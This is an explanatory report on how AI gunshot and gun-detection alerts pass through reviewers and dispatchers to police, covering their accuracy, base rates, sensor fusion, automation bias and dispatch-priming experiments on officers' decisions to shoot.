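# How AI threat alerts affect the use of force by police and security guards

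## From an alert to the use of force: the steps and the terms

Police officers and security guards often go to a scene because of an alert. An alert is a message, produced wholly or partly by software, that a threat may be present. Some alerts come from microphones that pick up suspected gunfire. The Associated Press article *Confidential document reveals key human role in gunshot tech* reported that more than 140 US cities had ShotSpotter, the best-known gunshot detector. Other alerts come from cameras whose software looks for the shape of a gun, or compares faces and number plates with a watchlist. Predictive policing software issues forecasts that mark a place or person as high-risk.

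A false alert can bring armed officers. In October 2025, police in Baltimore County, Maryland, drew guns on a Kenwood High School student after a camera system flagged him as possibly armed. He was holding a bag of chips, The Baltimore Banner reported. Whether alerts make such outcomes more common is harder to establish than this case suggests, because several steps lie between a sensor's detection and a drawn gun, different people make the decisions at each step, and most of the research covers only one step.

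### From the sensor to the officer

New York City's gunshot detection system follows the usual steps, which the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight* describes. The first is choosing where to place the sensors, which determines which residents will live with alerts. The city's roughly 2,000 sensors are mainly in the precincts with the most confirmed shootings. When they pick up a bang, the system passes on a short recording. According to *Police Technology*, a background paper on gunshot detection from the Illinois Criminal Justice Information Authority, the recording covers the two seconds before the event and the four seconds after. It includes the location if enough sensors caught the sound, but does not show who fired, at what, or whether anyone is still there.

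Software then classifies the sound. Detectors of this kind typically compute a score and issue an alert when it passes a threshold that the vendor or customer has set beforehand. A lower threshold catches more threats but also produces more false alerts, meaning alerts for threats that were not there. People who later act on an alert may never learn how narrowly the score passed the threshold. *Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop* (Adensamer and Klausner, 2021) distinguishes the "retail bias" of a single official, which affects only that official's cases, from the "wholesale bias" of a system that treats everyone with the same error. A badly chosen threshold is an example of wholesale bias.

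In many systems, a human reviewer then checks the machine's output. ShotSpotter's reviewers work for the company and have less than 60 seconds to confirm or change the machine's classification. They dismiss most of what the sensors pick up. The company instructs them, in a confidential document that the Associated Press obtained, to consider the cadence of the sound and whether the audio pattern looks like "a sideways Christmas tree". The company said in 2021 that reviewers reversed the software about 10% of the time. The alert that police receive therefore combines machine output with quick human judgment. It can include the number of shots, whether several people seem to have fired, and whether they seem to have used automatic weapons. The New York City Comptroller's list of these details includes no measure of how sure the reviewer was.

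The alert then goes to a control room. In New York, the police department's Operations Division receives it and routes it to a precinct, where officers see it on their phones. In other places it goes to a 911 centre, where the system is built around telephone calls. A call-taker speaks to the public and records the incident, and a dispatcher, sometimes the same person, sends officers by radio.

*How 911 callers and call-takers impact police encounters with the public* (Gillooly, 2020) traces one call through a 911 centre, the 2009 report that led to the arrest of the Harvard professor Henry Louis Gates Jr. after he had forced open his own jammed front door. The caller said she did not know what was happening, mentioned suitcases and suggested that the two men might live there. The call-taker asked whether they were breaking in and, although the caller never agreed that they were, treated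 the incident as a break-in. He could not simply forward her words because the dispatch software accepts only preset incident types. The dispatcher, who had to keep the radio message short, announced a possible break-in by two suspects. The sergeant who responded drove the wrong way down a one-way street to get there.

Gillooly, who has worked as a call-taker, traces this partly to training that treats sending too much as a much smaller mistake than sending too little. She also points to the death of Tamir Rice, a 12-year-old whom a Cleveland police officer shot in 2014. The 911 caller had said the gun was "probably fake", and the dispatcher did not pass that on. Neither call involved a machine, but an alert that goes out over the radio passes through the same preset categories and short messages, and a detector's uncertainty is at least as easy to leave out as a caller's.

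People who receive an alert can also miss its cancellation. In Baltimore County's schools, trained safety staff validate or cancel each camera alert before anyone calls the police, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). Other administrators receive the same notifications "for awareness purposes", and at Kenwood a principal reported an alert that reviewers had already cancelled.

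The officer or guard makes the final decisions about how to approach, whom to stop, and what to do with their hands and weapons. They often find nothing. New York officers went to all 940 alerts in June 2023 and confirmed a shooting at 13% of them. Most of the others were unconfirmed, meaning that officers found no evidence of gunfire, though someone may still have fired.

Much of the force police use comes at the end of a chain like this. Gillooly cites a review of 87 shootings by Las Vegas police, 65% of which began with a call, and one of 114 use-of-force incidents in Spokane, 66% of which began with a dispatch. These figures are a reason to study advance information, but they cannot show that it caused the force, because people also tend to call the police about the more dangerous incidents.

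### The ladder of escalation

Use of force here means physical coercion by an officer or guard. Escalation is broader and covers any move to a more coercive response. Police training often arranges responses as a ladder, or continuum. The National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, publishes an example that starts with an officer's mere presence and goes on to spoken commands. City of Richmond (2019) training material based on the same ladder describes the next rungs: grabs, holds and joint locks, then punches and kicks, then less-lethal methods. Lethal force is at the top.

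For alerts, the use-of-force continuum needs an earlier step, which is sending officers to the scene. The continuum counts an officer's presence as no force, but sending armed officers to a place where nobody would otherwise have gone is already an escalation, and every later step depends on it. The later steps are stopping a person, handcuffing them, pointing a weapon and shooting. Officers need not take these steps in order, and the National Institute of Justice notes that they may move between levels within seconds. The Kenwood student told a reporter that officers had their guns out before they used handcuffs (Griffin, 2025).

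Agencies disagree about where on the ladder force begins, above all about pointing a gun:

| Source | How it treats pointing a gun at someone |
|---|---|
| Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department | Lowest numbered category of force, and only if someone alleges that it broke policy |
| United States Park Police | Officers must document displays of firearms, which the order names separately from uses of force |
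| Stanford Center for Racial Justice | Deadly force, as is unholstering |

The Los Angeles rule comes from the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Reportable Use of Force and Force Categories*, and the Park Police rule comes from the United States Park Police's *General Order 3604* (2026). The strictest of the three is the Stanford Center for Racial Justice's *Policy on Firearms and Other Deadly Force*, a model for agencies to adopt. If an alert system led officers to point guns twice as often, one agency's force statistics could stay almost the same while another's doubled.

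The measured rate of force depends just as much on the denominator. According to Office of Justice Programs figures from the 1990s, police used or threatened force in about 1% of their contacts with people. A different study found that police used physical force in just under 20% of adult arrests, not counting handcuffing.

### What the law asks

US courts judge police use of force under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable seizures. Since *Graham v. Connor* (1989), they have applied an objective test, which is whether the force was reasonable from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene, without hindsight. According to a training text from the Federal Law Enforcement Training Centers (FLETC), the court asks what a reasonable officer could have believed on the same facts, and the actual officer's beliefs, good or bad, are not relevant.

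The facts a court weighs include what happened before the officer used force. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), an officer had stopped a driver after a radio alert about unpaid tolls, jumped onto the sill of the moving car and shot him. The lower courts had considered only the two seconds before the first shot, a limit the justices unanimously rejected. They held that earlier facts can show why a reasonable officer would have seen ambiguous conduct as threatening, or why the same conduct would have looked harmless. They did not decide whether an officer's own part in creating the danger counts, and sent the case back.

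So the content of an alert matters legally. A reasonable officer who has been told that a man has a gun will see a hand moving towards a pocket differently from one who has been told that reviewers cancelled the alert. A false alert does not by itself make the force that follows it unlawful. Because the test is based on circumstances "as then known to the officer", doubts left out of the radio message generally do not count in judging the officer. The Fourth Amendment binds the government, so private guards answer mainly to state criminal and civil law.

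### Counting the effect

A simple identity keeps the evidence in order:

force after alerts = number of alerts × chance that officers meet someone × chance of force once they do

It is true by definition if each chance is an average over all the alerts and "force" means the number of alerts that end in force. A system's effect is this total minus the force that would have occurred without the system. That baseline is rarely zero because, for example, residents phone in some of the same gunshots.

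Suppose, for illustration, that a system issues 1,000 alerts a year, officers meet someone when responding to 20% of them, and 2% of those meetings end in force, which makes four incidents. Without the system, residents' calls would have sent officers out 300 times. Callers can often describe a person, so suppose officers would have met someone on 30% of these calls and used force in 2% of the meetings, which makes 1.8 incidents. The system therefore adds 2.2 incidents a year. If the alerts also make officers warier, and the chance of force at a meeting rises to 3%, the system adds 4.2. If the alerts instead give officers information that lowers the chance to 0.5%, the system prevents 0.8 incidents a year, even though it more than doubles the number of meetings.

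This sum does not separate force against an armed attacker from force against a bystander, so a study of unjustified force has to split the alerts into true and false ones. It also leaves out what the officers would otherwise have been doing. New York officers spent about 427 hours in June 2023 on alerts that did not lead to a confirmed shooting. The police department said that officers already on patrol handle the alerts, so some of those hours might otherwise have gone to other stops, which carry their own risk of force.

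### Four routes from an alert to a change in force

Alerts can lead to more encounters by sending officers where no one had called them. Early research summarised by the Illinois Criminal Justice Information Authority found a 268% increase in "shots fired" dispatches after gunshot detection was introduced. More encounters create more occasions for force, even if officers behave as they did before.

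*Changed expectations.* What officers hear on the way can alter what they perceive when they arrive, an effect called dispatch priming. *Lights and Sirens* (Gillooly, 2022) measured this effect using more than 20,000 calls handled by 31 call-takers in southeast Michigan. Calls reach 911 call-takers almost at random, and some call-takers rate similar calls as high priority far more often than others do. Comparing call-takers can therefore separate the effect of the rating from that of the incident. According to a summary of the study by the Council on Criminal Justice (2024), a high-priority code inside dispatch made officers about 42 percentage points more likely to code the scene as high priority themselves. That is a large effect on perception, but these data have not been used to test whether it also affects the use of force.

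In a simulator, 62% of officers who had heard that a man might have a gun shot him when he pulled out a phone, according to the Inlander's *Study*, a newspaper account of the experiment. *A Multi-Site Study of Firearms Displays by Police*, which covers use-of-force incidents in four agencies, reports that officers were more likely to draw a gun when a dispatcher had sent them. Priming by the dispatcher may explain this, but so may differences between the incidents that dispatchers handle and those that officers come across themselves.

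Officers need a legal reason to stop someone, and they can cite alerts as one. Techdirt's *ShotSpotter Employees Not Only Have The Power To Alter Gunshot Reports* describes officers who justified pat-downs by saying that they knew the area for its frequent ShotSpotter alerts. No alert need have been active at the time. Of the ways alerts can lead to force, this is the hardest to measure, because an officer may have wanted to make the stop anyway and cited the alerts afterwards. The alerts would then have changed the paperwork, and perhaps the person's chances of challenging the stop, but not led to any additional use of force.

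*Better information.* An accurate message can make officers less likely to use force. In the same simulator experiment, only 6% of officers shot the man when the dispatcher had told them he appeared to be holding a phone. Hearing that the gun was "probably fake" would have given the officer who shot Tamir Rice this kind of information. An alert with an exact location, or a still image that officers can check themselves, might have the same effect if it arrives in time and someone passes it on.

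### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Priming can come from a human or a machine, but people may also give a message more or less credit because a machine produced it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reviews two opposite tendencies. People with automation bias follow a system's recommendation despite available information showing that it is wrong. They make errors of commission when they act on a wrong recommendation, as when an officer handcuffs someone over a flagged "gun" that is visibly a snack. They make errors of omission when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a guard stops watching the door because the camera has sent no alert. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to disregard a system after seeing it err, even when it is more accurate than the person's own judgment.

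Following an alert is therefore a bias only when people rely on the alert more than its accuracy warrants. Judging that requires knowing how often such alerts are true, which officers seldom know. Adensamer and Klausner observe that even well-understood technology remains a black box to most of its users, and that people often take it to be more objective than a human.

According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, time pressure and complex tasks increase over-reliance, and social accountability reduces it. Researchers have found automation bias mostly in diagnosis, which concerns present facts, and algorithm aversion mostly in predictions of what people will do later. If this pattern holds for officers, they are likely to trust a gun alert too much and a crime forecast too little.

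The pattern comes from cockpits, hospitals and sales forecasts, though, and a case at a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania shows how much depends on the setting. A technical fault there produced some wrong risk scores, and staff were less likely to follow the wrong ones, even when overriding a score required a supervisor's approval. They could compare the scores with the caller's account and the family's records, whereas an officer stepping out of a car has a few seconds and can check an alert only against what is in view. Gunshot alerts are diagnostic, but they also fit the pattern badly because officers who repeatedly arrive to find nothing can learn to discount them, including real ones.

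## How alerts are produced and how likely they are to be true

Whether officers are wrong to discount gunshot alerts depends on what share of the alerts are true. This share, called the positive predictive value, depends on both how well the detector works and how common the threat is where the detector is used.

### How microphones locate and classify a bang

A gunshot produces a muzzle blast, a short, loud pulse that spreads in all directions. Calhoun, Dunson and colleagues (2021), in *Precision and accuracy of acoustic gunshot location in an urban environment*, describe how ShotSpotter, their employer's system, turns such pulses into a point on a map. Each sensor is a microphone with a small computer and a GPS clock, usually on a roof or a pole. At each instant, its software compares the loudness of the next 50 milliseconds with that of the previous 50, and records a pulse when the increase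 exceeds a threshold. The threshold has to be low because buildings weaken the sound before it reaches the microphone.

The system locates a bang by comparing when the sound reaches different sensors. At 20°C sound travels about 343 metres a second, so if sensor B picks up the bang one second after sensor A, the source is 343 metres farther from B than from A. The points that fit this lie on a curve called a hyperbola. A third sensor adds a second curve, and the source is where the two cross. The curves can cross twice, so it takes a fourth sensor to guarantee a single answer. Seismologists find the epicentres of earthquakes in the same way, according to ShotSpotter's maker, now called SoundThinking. New York's system sends a sound to a reviewer only if at least three sensors pick it up, according to the NYPD's policy on the technology, *ShotSpotter* (2026).

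Echoes arrive late and would make the calculated location wrong, so the software searches for the largest set of pulses whose arrival times all fit one source. Echoes seldom fit because they reach each sensor by a different route.

In a test in December 2018, Pittsburgh police fired 324 rounds from three handguns at nine places. The system detected all 162 test firings, which were single shots or bursts of three, and located 96.9% of them to within 25 metres. Results from earlier field tests were worse. In a 2002 test, ShotSpotter detected 81% of shots and located 84% of those, according to the Illinois Criminal Justice Information Authority. Pittsburgh has an unusually dense network, though, and because the test consisted only of gunfire, it could not measure how often fireworks trigger false alerts.

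Arrival times cannot distinguish gunshots from fireworks, because the sound of either reaches several sensors. To tell them apart, the software takes two seconds of audio from each of the two nearest sensors and turns each recording into an image made of 19 tiles. Some tiles show the sound wave and its frequencies, while others show recent incidents nearby and the time of day. An image-recognition neural network then classifies each image separately, and the software combines the two results in the way that minimises missed gunshots. This leaves more false detections for the human reviewer to catch.

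Human reviewers labelled the recordings used to train the network. Calhoun and colleagues acknowledge that "ground truth", such as shell casings or video, is missing in the vast majority of cases, and they expect some labels to be wrong.

Reviewers hear the recordings and see the waveforms before they decide. The Associated Press reported that the company's confidential manual lists "100% certainty of gunfire in reviewer's mind" as a factor, but also lets reviewers override every other characteristic if the audio is compelling. In one Chicago murder case, the software classified a sound as a firecracker with 98% confidence, and a reviewer quickly relabelled it as a gunshot. The defendant, Michael Williams, spent nearly a year in jail before a judge dismissed the case for insufficient evidence.

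It is unclear whether the reviewer or the software was right in that case, and which is right more often. SoundThinking says its data on millions of incidents prove that human review adds accuracy. Geoffrey Morrison, a forensic scientist, told the Associated Press that he did not know whether the software and a reviewer together would outperform the software alone, and that the company should test this. Reviewers seldom overrule the software, but this is weak evidence that either is right, because the software learned from reviewers' labels and would also have learned any mistakes they make consistently.

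### How cameras find a gun

A camera detector treats video as a series of still images. Vendors keep most of the details secret, but *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (Dumitru and Spînu, 2026) gives the design and code of a complete system. Its neural network processes each frame in a single pass and draws a box around anything that resembles a weapon, with a confidence score between 0 and 1. The system discards boxes that score below 0.7 and issues an alert only if a box stays in roughly the same place over several consecutive frames. This filters out an umbrella that looks like a rifle for one frame, but an umbrella that looks like a rifle for several seconds may still trigger an alert.

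To reduce such mistakes, Dumitru and Spînu included training images of phones, wallets, banknotes and cards, which the network learned to leave unmarked. They used their fire and smoke detector to measure the benefit of waiting for several frames before giving an alarm. The extra checks reduced the number of harmless clips that caused a false alarm from 13 of 25 to one, and the detector missed one of 24 real fires with the checks in place. They tested the weapon detector on still images, so the benefit for guns is unknown.

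Guns are hard to detect in real footage because they may cover only a few pixels, the light and video quality may be poor, and other objects look similar (*Accurate and Efficient Two-Stage Gun Detection in Video*, 2025). *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (Rastogi, 2025) proposes using the person's posture as a further clue, but posture can also mislead. Maryland's inspector general for education traced the false alert at Kenwood High School to the student's hand movements and the position and reflections of the object he held, according to *What is Omnilalert?*, a Newsweek article on the school's system (Matthews, 2026).

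That system comes from Omnilert, whose staff review any detection that passes the threshold before they forward it to the school. The alert includes a still image, a short video clip, the time and the location, according to Omnilert. The images give camera reviewers an advantage over ShotSpotter's reviewers, who have only a sound to judge. School staff who receive the alert can also see the object in them.

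The confidence score depends on how closely an image resembles the weapons in the training data, which usually contain far more weapons than a school corridor does. The score is easy to misread as the chance that a gun is there. The Kenwood students' lawsuit alleges that the software put that chance at 90%. Engineers can adjust a site's scores to match the actual chance of a gun, but only if they know how often past detections there were true.

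### Positive predictive value

Three numbers determine the share of alerts that are true. The base rate, *p*, is the share of scenes that contain a real threat. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of those threats that the system detects. The false-alert rate, *f*, is the share of harmless scenes that set it off. Out of *N* scenes, the system issues *N* × *p* × *d* true alerts and *N* × (1 − *p*) × *f* false ones. Dividing the true alerts by all alerts cancels the *N*:

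positive predictive value = *p* × *d* / (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

When threats are rare, even a very small false-alert rate produces more false alerts than true ones. This is why a detector's results on test images are a poor guide to its results in a building. Dumitru and Spînu's weapon detector found 90.2% of the weapons in its test images, and its precision (the share of the boxes it drew that were right) was 94.3%. But about 80% of those images contained a weapon. Suppose that a detector finds 90% of guns and wrongly flags 1% of harmless images. If 80% of the images showed a gun, 99.7% of its detections would be true, but if only one image in 10,000 did, fewer than 1% of its detections would be true.

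A human reviewer can remove most false detections and still leave most alerts false, as a larger example shows. Every number in it is an assumption. A school district has 7,000 cameras, and each produces one false detection every 100 days. That would look excellent to anyone watching a single camera, but across the district it adds up to 70 false detections a day, or 2,100 in a 30-day month. One visible gun appears in a month, and the software detects it 95% of the time. A reviewer rejects 99% of the false detections and passes on 95% of the real guns detected. On average, that leaves 21 false alerts and 0.9 true ones a month, so about 4% of alerts are true.

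The result changes as follows if one assumption changes at a time:

| Assumption | False alerts a month | Share of alerts that are true | Share of guns missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 21 | 4% | 10% |
| No reviewer | 2,100 | 0.05% | 5% |
| Higher threshold, which halves false detections but detects only 85% of guns | 10.5 | 7% | 19% |
| Reviewer rejects 99.9% of false detections | 2.1 | 30% | 10% |
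| Ten visible guns a month | 21 | 30% | 10% |

Reviewers screen out far more false alerts than a higher threshold can. Raising the threshold nearly doubles the share of missed guns, and 93% of the alerts are still false. But reviewing is hard to do well for long. In this example, reviewers reject about 70 images a day and see a real gun once a month. People's attention drops when they monitor screens for rare events, and a reviewer who fears missing the one real gun has a reason to forward doubtful images.

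Baltimore County has about 7,000 cameras. Matthews reports the inspector general's findings that Omnilert's reviewers filtered out 96% of detections there and that fewer than 1% of the alerts they forwarded over two years required police notification. Matthews notes that the other alerts were not all errors, because some showed replica guns or other objects worth checking.

An alert with a low positive predictive value can still be useful. In the example, an alert raises the chance that a gun is present from almost nothing to 4%. That is a good reason for someone to look at the picture again, but a much weaker reason to send officers who expect to meet a gunman. If armed police responded to every alert in the example, they would deal with about 250 false alerts and 11 true ones a year.

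The base rate also varies by place and by night. Gunfire is more common in the precincts where cities put microphones than gunmen are in schools, so a gunshot alert is more likely to be true than an alert about a gunman in a school, if the detectors are equally accurate. On a night with many fireworks, however, the same microphones and reviewers will produce a larger share of false alerts than usual.

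### Combining several signals

One way to raise the share of true alerts is to require more than one sign of a threat. Sensor fusion means combining several signals, such as sound, video and database records, into one assessment. Bayes' rule gives the right way to do this, and it is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the signals = odds before × likelihood ratio of signal 1 × likelihood ratio of signal 2

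A signal's likelihood ratio is how many times more often it occurs when there is a threat than when there is none. Suppose the odds of a threat start at 1 to 99, a 1% chance, and a microphone alert has a likelihood ratio of 20. The alert raises the odds to 20 to 99, a chance of about 17%. An independent camera alert with the same ratio then raises them to 400 to 99, a chance of about 80%. Two signals that are each weak alone can together justify a strong response.

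Two detectors are independent if whatever causes a false alert in one does not make the other more likely to be wrong. If the second signal only repeats the first, its likelihood ratio is 1, and the chance that the threat is real stays at 17%. An operator who treats the repeat as independent evidence will put that chance at 80%. Most real pairs of detectors fall between full independence and pure repetition. Suppose the second detector fires in 95% of real cases and in half the cases where the first gave a false alert. Its likelihood ratio is then 1.9, and the combined chance is about 28%.

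Control room operators can easily double count evidence. A loud firework can trigger both a microphone alert and a resident's 911 call reporting gunfire, so the call may be weaker confirmation than it seems. ShotSpotter's classifier already uses recent incidents nearby and the time of day, so an operator who treats recent gunfire on the same block as a further reason to believe an alert counts at least part of that history twice.

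New kinds of detection can add to the problem. Flock Safety, best known for number-plate readers, is adding detection of "human distress" to its gunshot microphones, according to *Flock's Gunshot Detection Microphones Will Start Listening for Human Voices* (Guariglia, 2025). A firework at a street party can cause both a bang and a scream, which would look like two signals even though they had one cause and came from the same microphone.

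Good fusion also has to be able to lower the assessment, which it can't do if it only collects evidence of a threat. Suppose a camera covers the place where the microphones located a shot, and a calm street is only a fifth as likely after a real shooting as after a false alert. If the camera shows a calm street, the chance that the shooting was real falls from 17% back to about 4%.

Recent documents on police platforms mostly describe showing feeds side by side or using one feed to direct another. SoundThinking's *2025 Environmental, Social & Governance Report* (2026) describes a platform that connects gunshot alerts with number-plate readers, weapon scanners, searches of police records and software that suggests where to patrol. The company published 200,876 gunshot alerts in 2025. These alerts can automatically turn cameras towards the location, appear on live crime maps and pass into dispatch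 software, according to SoundThinking's *ShotSpotter Community and Privacy Protections*. In New York, a person still types each alert into the dispatch system.

In June 2026 SoundThinking also announced Field Agent, an AI assistant that answers questions about gunfire data and drafts briefings for officers before a shift. More than 20 agencies were testing it, and the company expects it to use vehicle data and outside sources later. SoundThinking intends staff to check the assistant's answers before acting on them. But a fluent summary of five feeds can omit that three of them come from the same bang, and someone who reads only the summary cannot check for this.

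In the code Dumitru and Spînu published for one such system, the "fusion" stage draws the latest result from each detector onto the newest video frame and raises a separate alarm for each kind of event. It does not calculate a combined probability, so the operator has to judge how much two alarms together mean.

Using one sensor to direct another can work much better. In January 2026, Cincinnati police responded to a ShotSpotter alert by sending a drone, which filmed two people fleeing from a vehicle, one of them limping. Officers arrested a suspect. The video was reliable whether or not the microphones had been right, and it would have been just as useful if it had shown children with firecrackers. The example comes from the vendor, which had no reason to include flights that found nothing.

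### Why accuracy figures disagree

In an answer to customers' questions, ShotSpotter (2021) gave its best-known figure, an accuracy of 97%, and put false positives at less than 0.5% of all reported gunfire incidents. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported that police in New York failed to confirm between 80% and 92% of alerts in the eight months that city auditors reviewed. Both sets of figures can be correct because an alert that police don't confirm isn't necessarily a false positive.

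According to Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023), which the vendor commissioned, the vendor counts an alert as accurate unless a police department reports a possible error and the vendor decides that one occurred. An alert therefore counts as accurate if officers search a street, find nothing and leave without reporting an error. The vendor recognises three kinds of error: issuing an alert when there was no gunfire, missing or dismissing real gunfire, and placing gunfire more than 25 metres from its true location. On this basis, Edgeworth found an accuracy of 97.63% in 2022, with false alerts at 0.36% of the 270,367 alerts published.

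Suppose 400 of every 1,000 alerts were false and police reported only four of the false ones. The official false-alert rate would be 0.4%, close to the published figure.

To check for this kind of weakness, Edgeworth removed the customers that reported the fewest potential errors and recalculated the accuracy rate. In the earlier edition, Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022), the largest drop was from 97.39% to 96.65%, for 2019. This shows that a few customers that rarely report errors do not distort the average much. The test cannot detect underreporting by all customers, and officers everywhere have little to gain from filing a ticket when they find an empty street.

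Missed gunshots are even harder to count. Both audits cite an estimate that 88% of gunshot incidents go unreported to police. If that is right, most of the shots that the microphones miss will also go unreported. The New York policy lets company staff search stored audio for a missed shot only if someone presents evidence of one, and the sensors delete their recordings after 24 hours.

The share of alerts that police confirm understates the share that are correct, because real gunfire may leave nothing for officers to find. Revolvers do not eject casings, people who fire from a car may drive off with the casings inside, and witnesses may not want to talk. The correct share is therefore probably between the confirmed share and the vendor's figure, which is a very wide range in New York.

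SoundThinking and its critics also disagree about whether anyone has tested the system properly. Max (2023), in *SoundThinking’s Black-Box Gunshot Detection Method*, argues that police and prosecutors adopted it without testing or vetting. SoundThinking's *Response to Campaign Zero Claims* (2024) rejects the charges that the company has never published validation results and that Edgeworth's audit is unreliable. The Pittsburgh test supports the company on validation results, but only for detection and location. SoundThinking now also tests new versions of its AI models on "golden datasets", which are fixed collections of labeled examples. These tests can show that a new version performs worse than the old one, but if an example is mislabeled, a wrong answer that matches the label is counted as correct.

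A better estimate would need sounds whose cause is known. Testers could fire guns and set off fireworks and other loud bangs at times the reviewers do not know, then count how many of each produce alerts. This would measure the detection and false-alert rates. To measure the positive predictive value in a particular city, police could thoroughly search the scenes of a random sample of real alerts and check any available video, whether or not the first officers found anything.

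### Independent tests of gun-detecting cameras

Even less independent evidence exists for cameras. ACLU analysts complain that it is hard to judge two vendors, ZeroEyes and Evolv, without complete information about their error rates, and that Evolv refused to sell a scanner to IPVM, a publication that tests security equipment. ZeroEyes advertises "over 1,000 real-world dispatches", but readers cannot judge accuracy from that count without knowing how many were false. The company also holds a designation from the US Department of Homeland Security. The designation required testing and shields ZeroEyes's customers from some liability after terrorist attacks, but it does not give schools an error rate they could use to plan their response.

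One test by a customer is public. EUSD's *Omnilert Gun Detection Test Performed 08/31/2022* describes how a school district had officers walk past its cameras one morning with guns in view. One car-park camera produced no detections, even though an officer drew a weapon and held it up well within the advertised range. Another produced two, both after the light had improved, although an officer had carried a rifle in front of it for a long time. A camera in an office lobby produced the most detections, seven, but the testers had expected many more.

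The test was small and informal. The district did not count how many chances each camera had, so the detection rate is unknown, and it did not measure false alerts. The software may also have improved since 2022. Still, the test suggests that the 95% detection rate in the worked example may be too high for some cameras, and that performance can vary greatly between cameras running the same software. A student injured in a shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 has sued Omnilert, alleging that its system failed to detect the attacker's handgun, but no court has ruled on the claim.

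A different technology also fell short in a recent trial at Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania. The detector looks for hidden weapons by measuring how people and objects disturb Wi-Fi signals. The school had hoped for 95% accuracy, but the detector kept flagging binders, metal water bottles and battery packs, and the superintendent said it was "not near 95%", according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026). The school switched it off before relying on it. The trial doesn't show how accurate camera systems are, but it shows that a school can discover a false-alert problem before officers start responding to the alerts.

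Maryland has begun a two-year official study of weapon detection in its middle and high schools. The first phase, due in December 2025, recorded which systems the schools use, according to the Maryland Center for School Safety's *MCSS Interim Report 2025* (2025). The published reports will leave out information about individual schools and school systems, so parents will not be able to look up how well the cameras in their child's school perform.

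## How advance information changes an officer's decision to shoot

If a reviewer passes on a false alert, the officer at the scene may be the last person who can notice the mistake. Researchers have tested how officers respond to false warnings, mostly in simulators and with messages written to sound like a human dispatcher's.

### Taylor's simulator experiment

In the best-known test, most officers who had heard about a gun beforehand shot a man who was holding a phone. Paul Taylor, a criminologist and former police officer, published it as *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force* (2019). It tested 306 officers from 18 agencies in two states. Most were men on patrol duty, and they averaged 11 years on the job, according to Police1's *How ‘dispatch priming’ can drive some disastrous shooting decisions*.

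Each officer stood in front of a blank screen with a laser training pistol and heard a radio call about a possible trespass by an unfamiliar white man, who was walking around a house and looking in the windows. About a third of the officers heard nothing more. Taylor randomly assigned the others to hear either that the man appeared to be holding a gun or that he appeared to be talking on a phone. The screen then showed a man who matched the description, with his hand in his jacket pocket. After a few seconds, he quickly pulled his hand out and pointed either a handgun at the officer or a phone, as if to film the officer.

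| Update on the way | Officers who shot when he pulled out a phone | Officers who shot when he pulled out a gun |
|---|---|---|
| He appears to be holding a gun | 62% | 100% |
| None | 28% | 100% |
| He appears to be talking on a phone | 6% | 100% |

Only about 50 officers in each group saw the phone, so the percentages are rough. The gap between officers who got the gun update and those who got no update is 34 percentage points, plus or minus about 18. Even the low end of that range, 16 points, would be a large effect for one sentence on the radio.

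A correct message about the phone prevented most of the mistakes that officers made without an update. A correct message about the gun made no difference to who shot, because every officer shot the armed man anyway. The experiment could therefore measure the harm of a gun warning but hardly any of its possible benefit. Taylor observed informally that when officers expected a phone and the man drew a gun, they shot "much later". In a real gunfight that delay could get an officer killed, so false reassurance is dangerous too.

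The phone update ruled out a gun and also told officers what the man had in his hand. A message saying only that reviewers had found no weapon would not tell them what the object was, and might prevent fewer mistakes.

Taylor attributes the results to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits one's existing beliefs and overlook the rest. Taylor points out in *Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information* (2020) that the phone update should have made little difference if the explanation were instead that officers put their own safety first.

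When Taylor asked the officers afterwards why they had or hadn't shot, they often cited the hand moving out of the pocket. He told the Inlander that none of them mentioned the radio message. An investigator who relies on an officer's own account of a shooting could therefore miss the influence of an alert.

The officers had some reason to heed the message. Taylor chose the object independently of the message, so it gave no information about the object, but the officers could not know that, and real dispatchers' warnings are presumably right more often than chance. An officer who ignored every warning would make different mistakes. The important questions are how much weight a warning deserves and when in the decision it takes effect.

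### The decision as evidence building up to a boundary

Psychologists often describe a quick choice between two options with the drift diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence and acts once enough of it points one way. Imagine a marker on a scale with "don't shoot" at the bottom and "shoot" at the top. Three numbers govern where it ends up:

- The boundary, *a*, is the distance between the two ends. A cautious officer has a larger *a*, and so needs more evidence before doing either.
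- The starting point, *z*, is the marker's initial position as a share of that distance. At 0.5 the officer is neutral. Anything higher is a bias towards shooting that exists before the object is visible.
- The drift rate, *v*, is the average speed at which evidence moves the marker. It is positive when the object looks like a gun and negative when it looks harmless.

Random noise also pushes the marker up and down, which is why it sometimes reaches the wrong end. The model adds a fixed time for seeing the object and moving the finger, which affects speed but not the choice. With noise of a standard size, the chance of shooting is:

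chance of shooting = (1 − e^(−2*vaz*)) / (1 − e^(−2*va*))

The table gives the chance that an officer shoots a man who is holding a phone, under four sets of made-up values. The drift rate is −2 in each.

| | *z* | *v* | *a* | Chance of shooting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 0.5 | −2 | 1 | 12% |
| "He has a gun" moves the starting point | 0.6 | −2 | 1 | 19% |
| "He has a gun" weakens the evidence from the phone | 0.5 | −1.5 | 1 | 18% |
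| Starting point moved, but the officer waits for more evidence | 0.6 | −2 | 1.5 | 9% |

Moving the starting point also has a benefit. If the man has a gun and the drift rate is +2, the chance that the officer fails to shoot falls from 12% to 7%.

A warning can make officers lean towards shooting before they see anything, or it can make a phone look more like a gun. Both can produce nearly the same number of mistakes, so error rates alone cannot separate them, but response times can help. Officers who already lean towards shooting need little further evidence before they fire, so many of their shots are very fast. When the evidence is weaker because a phone looks more like a gun, officers take longer to decide.

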